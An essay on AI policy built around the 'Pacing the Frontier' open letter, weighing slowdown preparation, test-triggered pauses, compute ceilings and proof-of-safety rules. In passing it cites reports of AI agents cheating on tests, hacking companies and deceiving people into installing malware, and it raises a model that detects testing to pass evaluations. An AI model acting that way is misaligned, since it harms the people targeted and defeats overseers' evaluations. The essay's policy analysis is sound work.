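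In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

The vagueness let people with very different convictions sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of their reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and that companies have to slow down together to survive. Neel Nanda said that a coordinated change of pace may be needed and would take preparation,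 so having the option was obviously good.

The letter is therefore much better evidence for preparing than for any particular estimate of the risk. The number of signatures adds little. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include many people who don't do research. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been nervous about signing, or never seen the letter. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees weren't defying them by signing.

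Under the decision rule, preparing for a slowdown can make sense even for someone who opposes one now. Suppose a slowdown would cost 1 unit and remove 1% of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that new evidence will soon put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and an 80% chance that it will put it at 1%. Its estimate today should be 6.8%, which is too low to justify slowing down. But if the estimate rises to 30%, a slowdown will be worth 3 units and cost 1, for a gain of 2. A 20% chance of gaining 2 units is worth 0.4, so the government should be willing to pay up to 0.4 units to have the tools for a slowdown ready. If the evidence will arrive too late for the government to use those tools, they are worth nothing.

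Nate Soares, whose own estimates are far higher than most signatories', thinks the letter understates the danger. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a city would immediately close a bridge if experts were so divided over it. I think he is right that the letter's opening line, which says a "dramatically better future" isn't guaranteed, is a mild way to describe what some signatories believe. But a city can close a bridge easily because drivers can take another one, whereas a large part of the dispute over AI is how much we would lose by stopping.

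### When a government may impose costly limits

The main argument for limits now is that they may be impossible to impose later. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. The columnist thinks rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough, even without extinction, and notes that governments already regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power. Amodei and Pachocki, who see their companies' unpublished results, both want a slower pace.

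Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that a government owes people reasons they can assess before it restricts them. Some lawmakers already try to meet that standard. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Anyone can read those reports and dispute them. They are good grounds for rules about security and incident reporting, but they don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so a rule that makes sense only in that case needs further justification.

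Tying costly limits to test results is one way to provide it. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer stop certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and tell other developers about the danger. People who disagree about p(doom) could agree in advance on what counts as failing. Rodriguez likes such checkpoints because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does, but she sees two weaknesses. A model that can detect that it is being tested may pass without being safe, and by the time a model fails, the dangerous system already exists and someone could steal it.

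As an alternative, she considers a speed limit, such as a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train one model. This would work before anything dangerous exists, and inspectors can count chips more easily than judge a model's intentions. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so the ceiling would become less effective each year. It would also slow safe and dangerous models alike, which makes it harder to justify to someone who thinks the risk is small.

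If Anthropic is right that a pessimistic scenario might look fine until very late, a government that waits for public proof of danger could wait too long. Asking for proof of safety instead can avoid some of this problem. According to Rodriguez, the outside testers who examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The public can check whether testers said that, and a minister could cite such a statement as a reason to delay a release without claiming to know the chance of extinction.

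The requirement could amount to a permanent ban on very capable models, because nobody may ever be able to prove one safe. Whether such a ban was worth it would again depend on p. A government could reduce this problem by requiring stronger proof for models that can do more damage. For example, it could ask for very little from a model that can only write letters and a lot from one that can break into power stations.

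A researcher's conviction can also help a government decide what to investigate. When a chief scientist says that unpublished results have alarmed him, officials can send inspectors to read the results, ask his less worried colleagues what they make of them, and publish a summary that leaves out trade secrets. If the results turn out to be unremarkable, officials should tell the public that too.
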